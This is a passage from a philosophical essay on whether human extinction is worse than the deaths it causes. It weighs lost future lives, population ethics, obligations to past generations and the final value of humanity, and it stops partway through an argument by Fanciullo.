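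The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that this reasoning applies as much to very long lives as to endless ones, a point John Danaher discusses for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If the argument is sound, it bears on any centuries that medicine might add to our lives.

Several philosophers, including Nagel and Fischer, reply that long lives need not become dull. People can gradually take up new interests, and many would welcome that. A woman of forty may share few aims with the girl she was at seven, but the girl still had good reason to want to grow up. Even if boredom were inevitable, someone who was free to die when it came would have gained the good years before it. If it set in at 300, death at 85 could still take away 215 good years.

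There are other reasons to give later years less weight. On McMahan's account, a person's ties to her future self normally weaken with time, so she has less interest now in what happens to her in three hundred years than in what happens next year. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them at once on tails, which suggests that they value additional years less the more they already have. He models this with a curve whose steepness comes from health economics, on which 400 more years are worth about five and a half times as much as 40, not ten times. Extinction just before medicine could extend lives this much would still be several times worse for its victims than extinction with no such medicine in prospect.

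The choice of alternative is especially important for AI, because the same technology might either extend people's lives or kill everyone. If an AI system killed everyone, each person would lose about 40 years of life compared with a world where AI was never built, but perhaps centuries compared with a world where it was built safely. The first comparison is relevant to deciding whether to build AI at all, and the second to deciding whether to spend another year making it safe, which also requires counting the people who would die during that year.

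## What extinction does to the living and the dead besides killing

Extinction could be worse than the same number of ordinary deaths even if people who will never exist don't matter morally. Before it kills people, it might spoil the lives of those who know it is coming, and it might also wrong people who are already dead.

### Life without successors

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks us to suppose that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after we die. The asteroid wouldn't shorten our own lives, yet he thinks few people would be indifferent to it, and he expects many to lose interest in what they had been doing. Cancer research is his main example. A cure may be decades away, and most of its value would lie in helping many people over a long time, so a researcher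 who knew about the asteroid would have little reason to continue. Without the asteroid, the same researcher works willingly, even though she knows she may well die before anyone finds a cure. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

The asteroid also kills everyone you love who outlives you by a month, which would be horrifying even if the rest of humanity survived. To remove that complication, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which the last recorded birth took place more than 25 years ago, so humanity can die out without anyone having to die early. James's characters nevertheless sink into apathy, and the British government opens national porn shops because people are losing interest even in sex. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of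 many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less how they went. He calls this the *afterlife conjecture*.

This loss of meaning seems most plausible for activities that people inherit and hand on. *Why should we care if humans die out?* (Sinclair 2020) mentions education, conservation, religion and sport, which get part of their meaning from a history that others will continue. Scheffler allows for exceptions. People in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain and would probably still value their friends. They might also go on playing games like Monopoly, whose goals never had a purpose outside the game.

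A more selfish explanation of the gloom is that the youngest people would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler asks us to imagine that robots will do it, and does not believe that everyone would then be calm. He also doubts that people would feel better if they had grown up knowing they were the last generation. He admits that these are guesses about psychology, and our only examples of people in an infertile world come from a novel. Even if he is right, the despair could be a mistake. Timmerman's *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) separates how people would react to such news from how they ought to react.

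Even if the despair were mistaken, it would be a harm, and possibly a huge one. If everyone became infertile tomorrow and lived another 40 years on average, and despair made those years half as good, the loss would be equivalent to 166 billion good years, half the loss from killing everyone tonight. A fast catastrophe leaves much less time for despair. If it killed everyone within a week of the first warning, and despair made that week worthless, 8.3 billion people would lose only about 160 million good years to despair.

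Torres gives a reason to think that the last week could be much worse than worthless. People often comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but during an extinction that would be false. Someone dying in an ordinary disaster can hope that her children will live or that others will rebuild. Nobody could honestly offer the last generation these hopes, so they might feel a hopelessness that no other disaster causes.

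On the other hand, extinction leaves no mourners. If the war in Parfit's example killed 99% of people and the 83 million survivors each grieved for ten years, that would be 830 million person-years of grief. To suffer as much before an extinction, all 8.3 billion people would have to feel equally intense despair for more than five weeks.

### If nobody sees it coming

None of this happens if everyone dies tonight without warning. People would go to bed believing that humanity had a future, and their work would matter to them until they died. If extinction does extra harm to the living only through what they feel when they learn of it, a sudden extinction does them no harm beyond their deaths.

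Scheffler can answer by distinguishing our confidence that others will live after us from the fact that they will. Suppose an all-powerful being offered people in the infertile world a choice between restoring humanity's future and a drug that made them falsely believe in one. Scheffler expects them to think the drug a poor substitute, because it would only make their activities seem worthwhile again. If they are right, the value of what we do depends on whether later generations will actually exist, so a sudden extinction could damage lives that seemed to be going well.

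If a woman who has spent thirty years on cancer research dies along with everyone who might have used her results, her work is lost in a way it would not be after an ordinary death, when her colleagues could still use it. She never finds out what has gone wrong, like Nagel's man whose friends betray him in secret. An Epicurean like Cushing, who thinks that only suffering harms us, will therefore deny that she has lost anything.

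Scheffler acknowledges that the afterlife conjecture would show only what we believe about value, and that we might be wrong. He thinks the belief is hard to reject for cancer research, or for work to keep a community or tradition alive, but he is less certain about a historian's study of Bulgarian military history. The belief is even less plausible for much of what fills a life, such as a good meal or an afternoon with a friend. These are over by the time the world ends, and it's hard to see how the ending could make them worse.

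The value of the years people have already lived also limits this kind of harm. People now alive have lived roughly 30 years each, or about 250 billion years in all. For Parfit's second step to be larger than his first, extinction would have to add the equivalent of about 325 billion lost life-years to the deaths. Even removing all the value of the years lived wouldn't be enough. Removing a tenth of that value, which still seems a lot, would add the equivalent of 25 billion life-years, less than 8% of what the deaths take. The 99% war would also have ruined many of the same projects already. The limit rises if we include people who died before the catastrophe, since their projects would fail too.

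Scheffler uses a scene from the film *Annie Hall* to raise a further problem. Young Alvy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. If our activities need a human future to be worth doing, and humanity is bound to end some day, Alvy's refusal seems reasonable. Scheffler replies that we want humanity to last long after us but don't require it to last forever. He isn't sure we have a reason for this, and he suspects that we don't know how to think about billions of years.

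If humanity must end eventually, some generation will be the last, and preventing extinction now may only pass the despair on to a later one. The philosopher James Lenman, whom Scheffler cites, argues that the timing of the end makes no difference from an impersonal point of view, though he thinks each generation has reasons to prefer that it come later. Someone who counts only people now alive can ignore this difficulty. For anyone else, the harm to the last generation is mainly a reason to postpone extinction, unless a later ending could be gentler.

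### Four reasons, two of them admissible

In 2017 the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asked which features of extinction could make it *wrong* to cause or allow it. She used contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle only for personal reasons, which concern what it would do to somebody. She considered four possible reasons against extinction:

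1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilization.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause them psychological trauma.

She argued that only the last two are admissible. People who never exist can't reject anything. If they could, we would act wrongly all the time, because we can't create every possible person. The end of civilization is not, in itself, a loss to anyone in particular. If people are distressed that humanity's progress will come to nothing, their distress counts, but as a form of trauma.

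On this view, killing everyone painlessly tonight would still be wrong, since anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed others to kill her. Everyone else's deaths would strengthen her complaint only if she knew about them, because of the distress that would cause her. Contractualists usually compare individual complaints without adding them up, so the theory gives no total to compare with the 8.3 billion deaths.

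Critics can say that Finneron-Burns's choice of theory excludes most of what is bad about extinction. Contractualism concerns what people owe to one another, and an outcome might be terrible even if no one broke such a duty. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek instead challenge her assumption that merely possible people have no claim to be created.

### Childlessness by choice

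It follows from Finneron-Burns's argument that extinction would not be wrong if everyone freely decided to have no children.

In practice, universal consent to extinction is hard to get. Today's babies can't give it, though they would be the ones left at the end. Adults who choose not to have children might not be giving it either, because they may be counting on other people to have them. Billions of free choices could therefore lead to an extinction that hardly anyone wanted.

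If Scheffler is right, many of these people would suffer for it. Suppose half of the 8.3 billion don't mind, and the other half find their remaining years a quarter less good. That is a loss of over 41 billion good years, even though no one dies early. The loss also counts on an equivalence view, because it is part of going extinct. But a principle that prevented it might have to force unwilling people to bear and raise children, and they could reasonably reject that. Contractualism therefore probably permits this extinction, even if many people regret it.

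### Wasting other people's sacrifices

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong our forebears who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity. The argument is clever because it addresses people who believe an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs someone, without asking them to count the unborn among those wronged.

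Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Michael, a stranger, gives Jeff part of his liver. He has no duty to do this, and it shortens his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Kaczmarek and Beard take it to be common sense that Jeff wronged Michael. Their principle, the *Unfinished Business Account*, is that if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond their duty, reasonably judging that it will let you achieve a greater good, you wrong them by failing to promote that good. On this account, if we let humanity die out, we would treat past generations as Jeff treated Michael.

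In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns replies that we would not betray anyone's trust, because trust needs an agreement and we made none with our ancestors. She argues that if you give your neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will start a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, they haven't betrayed you. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours have betrayed you but may be justified, since it might be too much to ask them to give up the kitchen. On their account, the neighbours disregarded a moral reason to make the most of the money, which came from your sacrifice and not from your wishes.

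Her more serious objection is that the argument assumes people benefit from coming into existence. If they don't, it is less clear what good extinction would waste. Kaczmarek and Beard admit this but think most moral theories allow the assumption. Many of us would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war in the 1980s, so we can't say we are better off than we would otherwise have been. Yet it seems right to be grateful to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders to prevent a launch during a false alarm. They add that only the people who made the sacrifices have a complaint against extinction, even though the benefits go to others.

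The argument also applies to sudden extinction, because it doesn't require the dead to notice anything. But it adds a wrong rather than a loss of welfare, and like Cushing's appeal to rights, it does so only if someone is responsible. For Kaczmarek and Beard, whether we have a duty depends on how worthwhile the past sacrifice already is, how much we would have to give up to make it more worthwhile, and how well the burden fits what we are disposed to take on anyway. They also hold that nobody can oblige us to sacrifice more than that person did.

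With these limits, the duty seems too weak to make people have children they don't want. It would be much stronger against someone about to release a lethal pathogen, because holding back requires so little sacrifice. But in that case, 8.3 billion living people already have an overwhelming complaint. The argument probably matters most when humanity could continue with modest sacrifice and nobody alive much minds whether it does. It gives no reason to think the wrong is as bad as billions of deaths.

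### The second death

The German philosopher Günther Anders, who became a mentor to West Germany's movement against nuclear weapons, thought extinction would affect the dead more directly. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders (1957) wrote that if today's mankind were killed, past mankind would die with it. He had called this a "second death" in a book published the year before. Pollmann's *The Second Death* explains that Anders asked how what once existed would differ from what never existed if nobody were left to remember it.

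In a passage in The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024), Günther Anders describes the forgotten past and the future that never comes as two nothingnesses. When no one is left to tell them apart, he writes, "they will melt into one single nothingness". In a later fable, he has Noah go out before the flood in mourning clothes, grieving for the people who will die tomorrow.

The obvious objection is that nothing can undo the past. If a girl was happy one afternoon in 1850, that will still be true when nobody is left to know it. Anders could reply that people want to be remembered, which Scheffler thinks is a reasonable thing to want, at least for a while. But most of the dead are already forgotten, because the people who knew them have died too.

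If the death rate was about what it is today, between three and four billion people have died in the past sixty years, and extinction would deprive them of some further decades in other people's memories. If those decades were worth a month of good life to each of them, their total loss would be about 300 million years, roughly a thousandth of the 325 billion years the living would lose. For the two losses to be equal, being remembered for those decades would have to be worth more than eighty good years to each of the dead.

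This may be the wrong way to measure what Anders had in mind. Pollmann says that Anders was talking about history no longer being passed on, not about the fate of individual people. If so, the loss isn't mainly to the dead, and how bad it is depends on whether humanity and what it has made have final value.

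## The loss of future lives

Apart from killing people, extinction harms the living and the dead too little to make Parfit's second step larger than his first. The absence of future people could make it larger, because there might be so many of them. The basic argument is that it is good when someone lives a good life, and extinction would prevent every such life from then on.

The argument may be easier to accept about the past. Suppose humanity had died out painlessly in the year 1000. Everyone alive at the time would have lost some decades, and none of the billions of people who have lived since would have existed. Many of us would call that absence the greater loss, and people in the year 3000 could think the same about our extinction. (Someone who thinks that people who never exist don't count will answer that we are merely glad to be here ourselves.)

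### From Sidgwick to the longtermists

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick stated the idea almost in passing in *The Methods of Ethics*, where he asks when a person may do something that would be disastrous if everyone did it. A single traveller can safely cross a bridge that an army might break, and he thinks celibacy is similar. If everybody refused to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, but one person may stay celibate because there is no danger that too many others will.

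Sidgwick made his verdict conditional on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals, so it depends on how good the missing lives would have been.

Nuclear weapons made the question urgent a century later. Schell distinguished the death of the species from the deaths of its members in 1982, and Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. New research suggested that smoke and dust from a nuclear war might chill the planet enough to kill everyone. Some people replied that this was only about ten times worse than the several hundred million deaths they already expected. Sagan thought they should also count the people who would never be born. He assumed a constant population, lifespans of about 100 years and another ten million years for humanity, which he took to be typical of a successful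 species. These assumptions give about 500 trillion future people. Parfit published his comparison of wars that kill 99% and 100% of people a year later.

Broome (2013) is more guarded in *A Small Chance of Disaster*. He gives tens of trillions as a very conservative estimate of how many people extinction would prevent from existing, but says only that these nonexistences might dominate our calculations, if they are bad. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) go further in *The case for strong longtermism*, arguing that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They compare humanity to a teenager deciding how hard to study, whose choice matters much more for the decades ahead than for this year's enjoyment.

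### The total view and its sum

The total view is the usual basis for this argument. If *w* stands for the welfare in a person's whole life, and *n* people ever live, then:

*value of a world = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ*

To find the cost of extinction tonight, we subtract the value of the world in which it happens from the value of the world in which humanity survives. People who are already dead have the same welfare in both worlds and cancel out, which leaves:

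*loss = welfare taken from people now alive + (number of future people × their average welfare)*

People now alive would lose about 332 billion good years. If each of Sagan's 500 trillion future people would have had 60 good years, the loss of their lives adds another 30 quadrillion years, or 90,000 times as much. Counting people instead of years gives a lower ratio, about 60,000 to 1, because it treats every death today as the loss of a whole life, even though most people now alive have already lived part of theirs.

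Small reductions in risk then become very valuable. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,300 present lives in expectation and, on Sagan's figure, 500 million future ones. The total view therefore favours preventing nuclear extinction over saving 100 million people from malaria unless the risk of war is below one in five million. For someone who counts only the living, that threshold is about 1.2%.

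This sum gives a good year the same value whenever someone lives it. Economists often discount the future instead. At a discount rate of 1% a year and a constant population, future people's loss shrinks from tens of thousands of times that of the living to about twice. But it is hard to defend discounting people's welfare merely because it comes later. At 1% a year, saving one person today would justify burying waste that will kill 20,000 people in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill report that moral philosophers almost unanimously reject this kind of discounting, although economists are more divided.

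### How many future people?

Some estimates are lower than Sagan's and others are higher. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, first considers the case in which humanity never leaves Earth. If 11 billion people live in each century and humanity lasts another million years, about 110 trillion more people will live, roughly a thousand times as many as have lived so far.

The numbers become much larger if people settle space. Newberry estimates about 10²⁷ lives for a civilization that fills the Solar System, assuming that it can use all the sun's power, some two billion times what sustains life on Earth, and that it lasts about 2.5 billion years. He also cites Bostrom's estimates that known physics allows at least 10³⁵ human lives, or 10⁵⁸ if we include digital people. Bostrom had already used such numbers in 2003 to weigh extinction against delay. The figure of 10⁵⁸ assumes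 that computers can run conscious minds, that such minds matter as much as ours, and that our successors spread across a vast region of space and devote its energy to running them. Doubt about any of these assumptions is a reason to give the figure less weight, but even a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10⁵⁸ lives leaves 10⁴⁶ expected lives.

A more serious doubt applies even to the modest estimates. Surviving one danger doesn't guarantee ten million more years, because there will be others. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction in every century, it could expect to last only about ten more centuries, and preventing a catastrophe now would mostly delay extinction until a later one. If the population stayed at today's level, 83 billion people would live in that time, outnumbering those alive now by 10 to 1 instead of 60,000 to 1.

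Longtermists answer that we should average over the possibilities. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts for the billion years that Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives a century, gives 100 trillion expected lives. Pessimism about the other 99.9% hardly changes that total. The arithmetic is correct, but most of the value then comes from an outcome we think very unlikely.

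Greaves and MacAskill use their estimates to compare two ways of spending $1 billion. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so the money would save about 250,000 people. They suppose that the same sum, well spent on AI safety, would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction by one in 100,000. They intend this figure to be cautious but admit that there is no hard evidence for it. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the AI safety spending saves 83,000 present lives in expectation, so someone who counts only people now alive should buy the nets. If even 100 trillion future lives are at stake, the AI safety spending saves a billion lives in expectation.

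Counting future people doesn't favour every attempt to prevent extinction. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that, on an estimate of 100 trillion future lives, detecting the remaining large asteroids would save 0.00003 lives per $100, about a thousandth as many as bed nets save.

### Averages and thresholds

Other impersonal views value populations differently. On the *average view*, a world is better if the average welfare per person is higher. On a *critical-level view*, a life makes the world better if its welfare is above some threshold *c* and worse if it is below. To compare them, suppose the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far, including us, average 30 good years if nobody dies early, and the 500 trillion future people would average 60. Let *c* be 20.

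| View | Value of a world | Extra loss if the 500 trillion never live | If there would have been twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Sum of *w* | 30 quadrillion good years | The loss doubles |
| Critical-level | Sum of (*w* − *c*) | 20 quadrillion | The loss doubles |
| Average | Sum of *w*, divided by *n* | 30 years off the average | The loss hardly changes |

On the average view, extinction involves an extra loss only if future people would be better off than people have been so far. If they would be worse off, their absence is an improvement, even if they would all have been glad to be alive. The loss is also limited. The first 900 billion future people would raise the average from 30 to 57 years, and the remaining 499 trillion would add only three more. If extinction happened tonight, the deaths of people now alive would lower the average by another 3.3 years, so the missing future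 people make the outcome about ten times worse, far less than 90,000 times.

The average view doesn't clearly give present needs more weight than the total view does. If humanity survives and another 500 trillion people live, saving a woman's life today raises the average by less than a ten-trillionth of a year. The average view therefore reduces the value of helping her as well as the value of the future. Someone who holds it and expects later lives to be better than ours may still give preventing extinction much higher priority than fighting malaria.

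The average view faces stronger objections. Parfit imagined a world in which tyrants torture most people and promise to torture any new children slightly less. Having those children would raise average wellbeing, but that hardly makes it good to have them. Mogensen adds that if the average includes animals, we couldn't decide whether human extinction would be bad without knowing how well wild animals have fared over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps how creatures on other planets are faring.

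*Variable-value* theories multiply average wellbeing by a number that rises with population size and then levels off. They approximate the total view when few people have lived and the average view when very many have. On these theories, extinction can be an extra loss even if future lives would be no better than past ones, though the size of that loss is still limited.

Critical-level views set no upper limit on the loss of future lives, but they can also turn that loss into a gain. If future people averaged 15 good years instead of 60, each life would count as −5, and their absence would improve the world by 2.5 quadrillion. The deaths of people now alive would still count in full, because these people exist in both outcomes and the threshold cancels out. But the 332 billion years they would lose are tiny by comparison.

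This matters most for the largest estimates. Mogensen discusses the economist Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy run by digital copies of human minds, many of which would exist only for the minutes or hours needed to finish one task. Even if such a copy enjoyed its life, that life would contain far too little welfare to reach a threshold of 20 years. A future full of these copies might therefore be wonderful on the total view but catastrophic on a critical-level view.

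Broome and others have supported a positive threshold partly because it favours long lives. One life with a welfare of 10 seems better than two half as long with 5 each, and if *c* is 2, the long life counts as 8 and the two short ones as 6 together. But a threshold can also imply that adding a few miserable people is better than adding many people with good lives, which is hard to believe. If *c* is 20, adding 100 people who have 15 good years each makes the world worse by 500, while adding ten people whose lives are bad enough to count as −10 each makes it worse by only 300.

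### The repugnant conclusion

People look for alternatives to the total view mainly because it implies what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. Suppose one world has ten billion people with wonderful lives, each with a welfare of 80, for a total of 800 billion. Another has a trillion people with lives barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1, for a total of one trillion. On the total view, the second world is better. Parfit pictured the people in such a world as never suffering but having nothing except "muzak and potatoes".

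The conclusion also affects the calculation about extinction. Sagan's 500 trillion people would together match the 332 billion years that the living would lose even if each whole life contained only as much good as about six ordinary good hours. Few people would think it worth letting everyone now alive die early so that such lives could exist.

One answer is to accept the conclusion. *On Theory X and What Matters Most* lists Broome, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer among the philosophers who don't think it disqualifies a theory, and Sidgwick didn't find such results implausible either. The conclusion may seem worse than it is because we are bad at imagining very large numbers and may picture a life "barely worth living" as worse than it would be.

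A better answer here is that the repugnant conclusion compares two populations, while extinction leaves none. Someone can believe that no number of muzak-and-potatoes lives is better than ten billion wonderful ones and still think it terrible if neither population ever exists. They need a theory that allows both claims, and Mogensen describes one. It measures welfare with two numbers, one for higher goods such as creativity and understanding and another for simple pleasures. It totals each separately and compares worlds by their higher goods first, using simple pleasures only to break ties. A wonderful life then outranks any number of muzak-and-potatoes lives, but 500 trillion wonderful lives are still far better than ten billion.

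This theory also has the awkward consequence that the smallest amount of higher good outweighs any amount of simple pleasure. Limiting the total value that good lives can add causes problems too. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that if suffering keeps its full weight while happiness counts for less and less, a world with one wretched life in every ten billion can go from very good to very bad just by growing. On such a view, we might have reason to avoid a long and happy future.

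The repugnant conclusion is therefore a reason to distrust estimates like 10⁵⁸ when they assume that the available energy is used to support as many lives as possible. If our descendants' lives would be about as good as the better lives people have now, it is a much weaker reason to doubt that extinction would be a great loss.

### Tiny probabilities of vast numbers

Another objection is that this reasoning lets tiny chances of huge benefits determine our choices. Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people on average, but it would almost certainly save nobody, and the thousand would die. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls it fanatical to prefer such gambles however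 small the chance of success, and argues for a theory of choice that avoids this.

Such a theory is hard to construct. Suppose someone offers to replace the certainty of saving 1,000 people with a 90% chance of saving 10,000. That seems worth accepting, as does replacing that with an 81% chance of saving 100,000, and so on, with the chance falling by a tenth each time while the number of people grows tenfold. After about 260 such exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. Anyone who wants to avoid preferring that tiny chance to the certainty of saving 1,000 people must refuse one of the exchanges, although it looks just like the one before, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory must be reckless, favoring tiny chances of enormous gains, or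 timid, rejecting any gain, however large, to avoid a slight increase in risk, or else allow that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

Since every option is unattractive, the paradox doesn't show that we should always choose the one with the largest expected value. With 10⁵⁸ lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁵⁰ would be worth 100 million lives. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so it seems more reasonable to distrust the calculation than to act on it.

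But the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on such small probabilities. People wear helmets to avoid risks of about one in a million, roughly the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and this isn't considered fanatical. If a government could cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 for $1 billion, that probability would be about ten times larger. According to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism still holds even if we ignore very small probabilities.

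The objection is stronger against a private donor. If the benefit is proportional to the amount given, someone who gives $10,000 towards that billion lowers the risk by one in ten billion, when the same money could have bought nets that would probably save two or three people. Greaves and MacAskill can think of few everyday choices that depend on a chance so small. Yet 100,000 such donors could fund the whole project, and if each treated their contribution as zero, together they would forgo a reduction in risk that each might think well worth funding.

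## The value of humanity itself

The argument from lost future lives assumes that adding happy people to the world is good. Many philosophers deny this, though some of them would still be very sorry to see humanity die out. In *On maximizing happiness*, Jonathan Bennett (1978) counted only the welfare of people who actually exist, now or later. On this view, having a miserable child creates real misery for somebody, but nobody misses out when a couple decides not to have a happy child. Bennett nevertheless took what he called a "pro-humanity stand" and hoped the species would continue.

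Several philosophers try to justify this hope by appealing to the value of humanity itself, or of projects it has begun, rather than to the happiness of future people. If they are right, extinction is a loss beyond the deaths of people now alive, even if we have no reason to create happy people.

### Keeping a valuable thing in existence

The philosopher Johann Frick made the best-known proposal in 2017. In outline, it runs:

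1. Humanity has final value. Like a natural wonder, a culture or a great work of art, it is valuable for its own sake.
2. The fitting response to such a thing includes a readiness to preserve it.
3. So we have reason to make sure that humanity survives.

Many people already think this way about animals. Someone who would regret the extinction of tigers usually thinks there should continue to be tigers, without meaning that extinction would be a misfortune for the tigers who are never born or that every extra tiger makes the world better.

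Frick's argument gives us no reason to make humanity as numerous as possible, because the final value belongs to humanity as a whole. A world of 16.6 billion people contains one humanity, just as a world of 8.3 billion does. If people freely chose smaller families until the population settled at one billion, the argument would give us no reason to regret the decline. It would apply only if the decline seemed likely to continue to zero.

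On the total view, a larger population can make up for a shorter future. A population of ten billion lasting a million years and a population of ten million lasting a billion years both add up to ten quadrillion years of life, so the total view ranks the two futures equally if the lives are equally good. Someone who wants to preserve humanity has a reason to prefer the second, because humanity lasts a thousand times as long.

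Frick was replying to Lenman's argument in *On becoming extinct* (2002) that the date of an inevitable extinction makes no impersonal difference. But nothing else that we preserve lasts forever either. A fresco will crumble eventually whatever a restorer does, and she still has a reason to stop it from crumbling this year. (What we would have to preserve in humanity's case is less clear, because, as Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’*, what counts as humanity depends partly on what we value about humans.)

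### Cohen's conservatism

The second step of Frick's argument needs support, because we could respond to the value of things by trying to bring about as much value as possible, destroying old things whenever better ones could take their place. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, rejects this approach and defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when we could replace it with something more valuable. If a museum melts down a fine bronze to cast a slightly better one, it treats the first statue as valuable only for the beauty it contains. Cohen thinks we should value the statue as the particular thing it is. We may also value a thing for its special relation to us, as people value a wedding ring.

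Suppose humanity could be replaced by a slightly wiser and happier species. Someone who wanted only to maximize value would have to welcome the exchange, while someone with Cohen's bias could refuse it. Extinction with no successor is an easier case, because we would lose something valuable and get nothing in return.

*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) offers a possible explanation of Cohen's cases that doesn't rely on his bias. On this explanation, a thing can have final value because of its history, though the paper allows that we may still feel a stronger reason to preserve historic things than to create new ones. If history can be a source of final value, a new species would lack value that humanity has acquired over 300,000 years, and even a person who only wants the best outcome could count the loss of that value.

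A more serious problem is that we have no reason to preserve some valuable things. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, gives the example of a sandcastle. We may be sorry when it disappears, but he doesn't think we would have reason to keep it forever, even if we could do so without making it less valuable. Humanity may be something we do have reason to preserve, like a cathedral, but its final value alone doesn't show this.

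Nebel considers two other grounds for conserving things. One, from Scheffler, is that we have reason to preserve valuable things if we value them, because part of valuing something is seeing reasons to preserve it. This explains why people who care about humanity have reason to save it. But the reason would disappear if everyone stopped caring and freely chose to have no children. Scheffler therefore needs his further claim that humanity's value gives us some reasons that don't depend on our attachment to it.

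Nebel's own proposal is that we should conserve valuable things for which life can go well or badly, out of concern for their good. People clearly qualify, but it is doubtful that humanity has a good of its own, apart from the good of its members. If it doesn't, the proposal supports protecting the 8.3 billion people now alive but adds no reason to want others to follow them.

### Unfinished business

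Wanting to preserve humanity is compatible with wanting it never to change. Knutzen (2023) notes in *Unfinished Business* that on Scheffler's account, culture might as well stand still indefinitely. Bennett, by contrast, felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon" because humanity has started long undertakings that it hasn't completed. He regarded this as a personal preference, but Knutzen thinks there is an argument in it.

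Knutzen's main example is science. Its goal is a systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to it by building on what earlier ones learned. Art seems different, because later artists don't get closer to a goal that earlier artists had. Art may have what Knutzen calls *perpetuation-value*, the value of continuing, but it makes no sense to ask whether it would be good to finish it. Science also has *progress-value*, the value of completing a worthwhile project or bringing it closer to completion. The goal must be worth reaching in its own right, because completing a pointless task doesn't make it worthwhile.

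Some of our most urgent aims do not support this argument. We have strong reasons to make sure nobody goes hungry, but they are reasons to feed whoever exists, and we could satisfy them by having no descendants. But finding out whether intelligent life exists elsewhere in the universe might be a reason for humanity to continue.

Knutzen thinks scientific progress can matter even when it doesn't make people better off. He imagines two possible futures in which people are equally well off, but they find a unified theory of the physical forces in only one. He considers that future more meaningful and thinks we have some reason to prefer it.

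Knutzen raises an objection to this himself. Suppose people all over the world formed a chain of lights that made a beautiful pattern from space. If nobody ever saw it and taking part did nothing for the participants, the exercise would be pointless. Progress that makes no one better off may seem just as pointless. Knutzen answers that science is organized around a real value and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. The appeal to meaning doesn't help much, because a meaningful life is plausibly better for the person who lives it. He therefore has to rely on the claim that it is good that someone understands nature, even if nobody benefits. Many scientists would probably agree, but it is hard to persuade anyone who doesn't.

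Extinction would also involve no loss of progress-value if humanity had finished its projects or had never begun any. Knutzen accepts this because he offers the argument as one reason among several. The argument implies that extinction this century would be worse, in this respect, than extinction in the distant future, when science had gone as far as it could.

### Would rational activity explain it?

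Perhaps humanity is worth preserving because humans think, plan and act for reasons. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, the philosopher Owen Clifton examines this idea as a rival to the utilitarian concern with the sum of happiness. Clifton starts from the thought that failing to postpone extinction is terrible if we lose a utopia as a result, but not if we lose a dystopia. The sum of happiness doesn't explain this difference, because a vast police state whose people have lives barely worth living may contain more happiness than a smaller utopia, as in the repugnant conclusion.

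Clifton concludes, with regret, that rational activity does no better. People in a police state also reason and make plans, and there may be far more of them, so the total amount of rational activity could be greater there. Critics of utilitarianism often say that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to make happy people. Clifton similarly argues that we have reason "to make people rational, not to make rational people". The value of teaching a child to think doesn't give anyone a reason to have a child who will think.

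The second objection doesn't apply to Frick's argument, which is based on the value of humanity as a whole and not of each rational person. The first objection is harder to avoid, because humanity survives in the police state as well as in the utopia.

### When survival requires bad lives

As Fanciullo (2024) points out in *Why prevent human extinction?*, Frick says that humanity's value is a reason for it to continue "in a flourishing state", not just to survive. But if both humanity's own value and the welfare of future people matter, they can conflict, and Fanciullo argues that nobody has a plausible way to settle the conflict.

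Suppose a disaster has made the surface of the Earth permanently uninhabitable. The survivors can have no children and live out their lives in comfort, or they can found underground cities in which a trillion people will live over the coming ages. Nobody dies early in either case. Some of the trillion will have lives barely worth living, which count as 1 each. The others will have lives that are just bad enough not to be worth living, which count as −1 each. With these figures added, Fanciullo's argument runs:

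1. If all trillion lives are barely worth living, survival is better than extinction. If all of them are barely not worth living, it is presumably worse.
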